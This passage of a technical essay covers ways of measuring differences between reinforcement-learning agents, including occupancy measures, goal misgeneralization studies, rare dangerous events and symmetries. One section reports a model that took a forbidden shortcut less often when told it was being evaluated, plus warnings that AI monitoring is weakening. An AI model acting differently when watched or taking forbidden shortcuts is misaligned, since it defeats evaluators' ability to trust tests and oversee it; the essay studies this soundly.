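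Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove the theorem for infinite state and action spaces as well. Their version also covers tasks without a discount if the state-action space can be divided into countably many pieces, each with a finite expected number of visits. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits an earlier proof of the result to Borkar in 1988. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, use a related theorem from Puterman's textbook, in which the memoryless policy may also depend on the time step. That policy matches the original agent's distribution over states at every step, so recording visits separately for each step still doesn't distinguish the two.

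This is why policies and occupancy measures correspond one-to-one only when the policies are memoryless. Liu and colleagues use this correspondence to justify their measure of behavioural diversity. Nkhumise and colleagues likewise restrict their two training indices to memoryless policies. The restriction excludes even an agent that picks one of several memoryless policies at the start of each episode, because it has to remember its pick.

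Differences in episode length can also stay hidden, as an example from Laroche and colleagues shows. The environment has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". Suppose an agent always presses "continue" nine times and then "stop". Without discounting, its memoryless counterpart stops with probability 1/10 at every step. The counterpart also averages ten presses per episode, but it stops at once in 10% of episodes and makes more than 20 presses in 12% of them. This difference would matter in a task such as timing an oven.

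Mutti and colleagues study exploration with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to explore both. The best memoryless policy picks a room at random each time the agent is in the middle. If it picks each room with equal probability, it explores the same room twice in half of its episodes. A policy with memory can explore both rooms in every episode. Averaged over many episodes, both policies cover the rooms evenly.

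### Comparing longer stretches of behaviour

Recording several moves in a row distinguishes the touring agent from the wandering one. If each record contains a starting square and the next k moves, the touring agent produces only two sequences, each with probability ½, while the wandering agent produces all 2ᵏ sequences equally often. The total variation distance is then 1 − 2^(1−k).

| Moves per record | Total variation distance | Possible records |
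|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 320 |
| 9 | 0.996 | 5,120 |

Two moves are enough here, but an agent that changes direction on every hundredth move would need much longer records. The number of possible records grows exponentially with their length. The pendulum's 1,000 cells allow up to a billion sequences of three states.

Comparing whole trajectories detects every difference that appears during an episode, including differences that don't matter, such as useless button presses. It also requires a sensible ground metric between trajectories, which is harder to choose than one between states. The trajectory encoder that Kanervisto and colleagues tested avoids this choice but takes a lot of computation.

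A less demanding compromise is to summarize each episode. If the summary lists the number of visits to each square, the touring agent's list for a nine-move episode always has a 1 for every square, while the wandering agent's list usually has some zeros. Pacchiano and colleagues' distance between such lists would separate the two agents using only ten numbers per episode. But it can't separate the clockwise agent from the anticlockwise one, because the lists omit the order of visits.

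None of this covers agents that remember earlier episodes. Laroche and colleagues point out that such an agent has no fixed occupancy measure, since its behaviour may change from one episode to the next. One can find a memoryless policy that matches a pooled set of its episodes, but that policy doesn't describe what the agent will do in the next episode.

### States that the tests never reach

Two agents may behave identically throughout testing and differently elsewhere. Even a comparison of whole trajectories then gives a distance of zero.

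The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end and collecting it was the only source of reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but seems to pursue a different goal than the intended one.

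An agent that runs to the right and an agent that seeks the coin can visit exactly the same states and earn the same return in the training levels. Testing them in changed levels would reveal the difference, because the distance between them would be large there.

The differences that then appear depend on how the environment is changed. Placing the coin at random shows that the agent does not seek it, but the agent could be seeking either the right-hand side or the wall at the end. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so moving right describes its behaviour better than seeking the wall. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. An agent that followed shape instead of colour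 would have looked the same in training.

More varied training can also reduce the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the changed levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without reward information, also generalised correctly.

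A small share of varied levels is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games, including one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. They varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a simpler substitute, such as going to the corner, require different behaviour. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in two of the games pursued the substitute unless this share was at least about 10%. In the third game, 1% was enough.

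Reading the policy could reveal differences without the agents having to visit new states. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which choose an action by applying a series of simple tests to the state. In a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved during training, the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When the goal or the lava was moved, the agent got stuck, which confirmed this. This method works only if the tree is small enough to read, and a large neural network has no such series of simple tests.

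Agents built on language models pose a further problem because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls evaluation awareness. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described there as very tentative, in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 could solve a task with a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

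The extra line is part of the state, so a model that responds to it is following one policy in two different states. A distance measured in recognisable tests describes only the test states, and two models that match there may differ once people use them. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment to make tests harder to recognise, but a later model may still notice some other clue. Observing agents in actual use avoids having to infer their behaviour from tests, although AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

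### Rare but grave events

A difference can also be fully recorded and still barely affect the distance. If two delivery robots behave alike, except that one spends 0.1% of its time on a railway line, the total variation distance between them is 0.001. Two robots that keep to opposite sides of the pavement are at a distance of 1, although both may be safe.

The return can be more informative than the distance here. Suppose ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1, each step on the railway line has a reward of −10,000, and the discount is 0.99. The return gap between the two robots is then about 0.001 × 100 × 10,000 = 1,000, while the highest possible return is 100. Total variation still limits the return gap, but that limit also depends on the range of the rewards, which the distance doesn't include.

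A Wasserstein distance can give the railway line more importance if the designer places it far from all other states. If it is 1,000 away from every other state, spending 0.1% of the time there adds 1 to the result. But the designer has to know in advance that the line is dangerous, and in that case reporting the time each robot spends there is easier to understand.

KL divergence doesn't remove this requirement. It is infinite if one robot goes somewhere the other never does, even if that place is a harmless flower bed. And if the safer robot spends just one step in 100,000 on the line, the KL divergence from the dangerous robot to the safer one is only about 0.004.

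Another remedy is to compute a separate distance for each starting situation and report the largest one. Suppose the dangerous robot uses the railway line only when a particular road is closed, which happens in one episode out of 1,000, but then stays on it for nearly the whole episode. The distance for episodes with the closed road is close to 1, even though the average over all episodes is tiny. This method finds the difference only if the evaluators think to include the closed road among the starting situations.

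Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate a similar search during training. They explain that if returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the substitute goal lowers the return in only a share α of the levels, an agent that pursues it loses at most α in average return. Ordinary training that stops within α of the best return may therefore settle on that agent. By the same reasoning, if two agents act alike in all the other levels and every level has equal weight, the total variation distance between their occupancy measures is at most α.

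Their remedy is to choose levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's actual return. A program called an adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. In the game with the cheese, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the original levels separated the two goals, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version worked in all three games with as few as one such level in 100,000.

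That version found the best possible return by solving each maze exactly, which is rarely possible outside small games. When the adversary instead estimated the best return from the agent's past scores, its most flexible form did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game. The methods also need the reward to be correct in the rare levels, so an adversary won't find a railway line that the reward ignores. Someone comparing two finished agents could use a similar search to find situations where the states they visit differ most, but it would find harmless differences as easily as serious ones.

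### Different environments and bodies

Comparing visits requires a shared environment, which, as Kanervisto and colleagues note, can be hard to arrange for real robots.

Suppose two buildings have the same layout as the two-room example, but the door buttons in the second are wired the other way round. An agent that always presses "left" ends up in the left room of the first building and the right room of the second. With a discount of 0.9, the total variation distance between its state-visitation distributions in the two buildings is 0.9. The distance between this agent in the first building and an agent that always presses "right" in the second is zero, although the two agents press opposite buttons.

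If both agents can run in both buildings, comparing them within each building removes the effect of the wiring and gives a distance of 0.9 in both. It also shows how much each agent's behaviour depends on the environment. The results still cover only those two buildings, and a third might reveal other differences.

Agents with different bodies usually can't run each other's policies, since a policy for a four-legged robot can't control a two-wheeled one. We can still record something they share, such as their position on a map. This shows whether both robots take the same route, but not whether the legged robot walks in a way that will soon wear out its joints.

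The Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within each agent's own record, does not require the agents to share a state space, but it is affected by size. If a robot and a half-size copy walk in exactly the same way, every distance in the large robot's record is twice the matching one in the copy's, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between them is above zero. Rescaling both records removes this difference, but it also removes any real difference in how far the robots roam. The method may also match states that are arranged similarly but serve different purposes, such as a loading bay and a charging point.

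One can compare game-playing agents by their results against the same opponents, as Liu and colleagues do for response diversity. This works even if the agents have quite different internal states or controls, but it cannot distinguish agents that win the same games in different ways.

### Mirror images

Two agents can be a large distance apart and still function the same. For example, one robot may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, or one may limp on its left leg and another on its right. The same is true of the left-going and right-going agents when both rooms give the same reward.

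If the designer knows the symmetries of the task, they can transform one agent's distribution by each symmetry in turn and keep the smallest distance:

D_sym(p, q) = min over g of D(p, g(q)),

where g is a symmetry, including the one that leaves everything unchanged, and g(q) is the distribution q after applying it. Swapping the two rooms makes the distributions of the left-going and right-going agents equal, so the total variation distance between them falls from 0.9 to zero. For occupancy measures, the transformation must change the actions as well as the states. A reflection of the ring, for example, turns the clockwise agent into the anticlockwise one only if it also exchanges the two directions of movement.

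A transformation counts as a symmetry only if it preserves the starting probabilities, the transitions and the rewards. If only the left room gives a reward, the rooms are no longer interchangeable, and treating them as if they were would hide a return gap of 9. Left and right aren't interchangeable for a car on a public road either. Real machines also tend to be only roughly symmetric. If a robot's right motor is slightly stronger than its left, it is unclear exactly when two mirrored gaits stop being equivalent.

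Removing mirror images is not always useful either, because if one way around an obstacle gets blocked, the other can serve as a backup.

A bisimulation metric, which compares states by their rewards and by the states they lead to, can find some equivalent states without a list of symmetries. The version that Liu and colleagues quote defines the distance between two states as

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [(1 − c) × |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c × W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a))],

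where c is a weight between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance W uses d itself as its ground metric.

In the two-room example, the agent stays in its room whatever it does. If both rooms give a reward of 1, the distance d between the rooms satisfies d = c × d, so d is 0. If only the left room gives a reward, the equation becomes d = (1 − c) + c × d, so d is 1. With d as the ground metric, the distance between the left-going and right-going agents is 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, as one would want.

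However, the formula compares actions by name. Suppose a corridor has five squares with a reward at each end. Squares 2 and 4 are mirror images, but moving left reaches a reward only from square 2. The metric therefore treats them as different. Fixing this requires matching "left" in one square with "right" in the other.

A bisimulation metric also ignores every difference that does not affect reward. If all states and actions give the same reward, the distance between any two states is zero, and so is the Wasserstein distance between any two agents. The metric then misses the same differences between agents as a comparison of their returns would.
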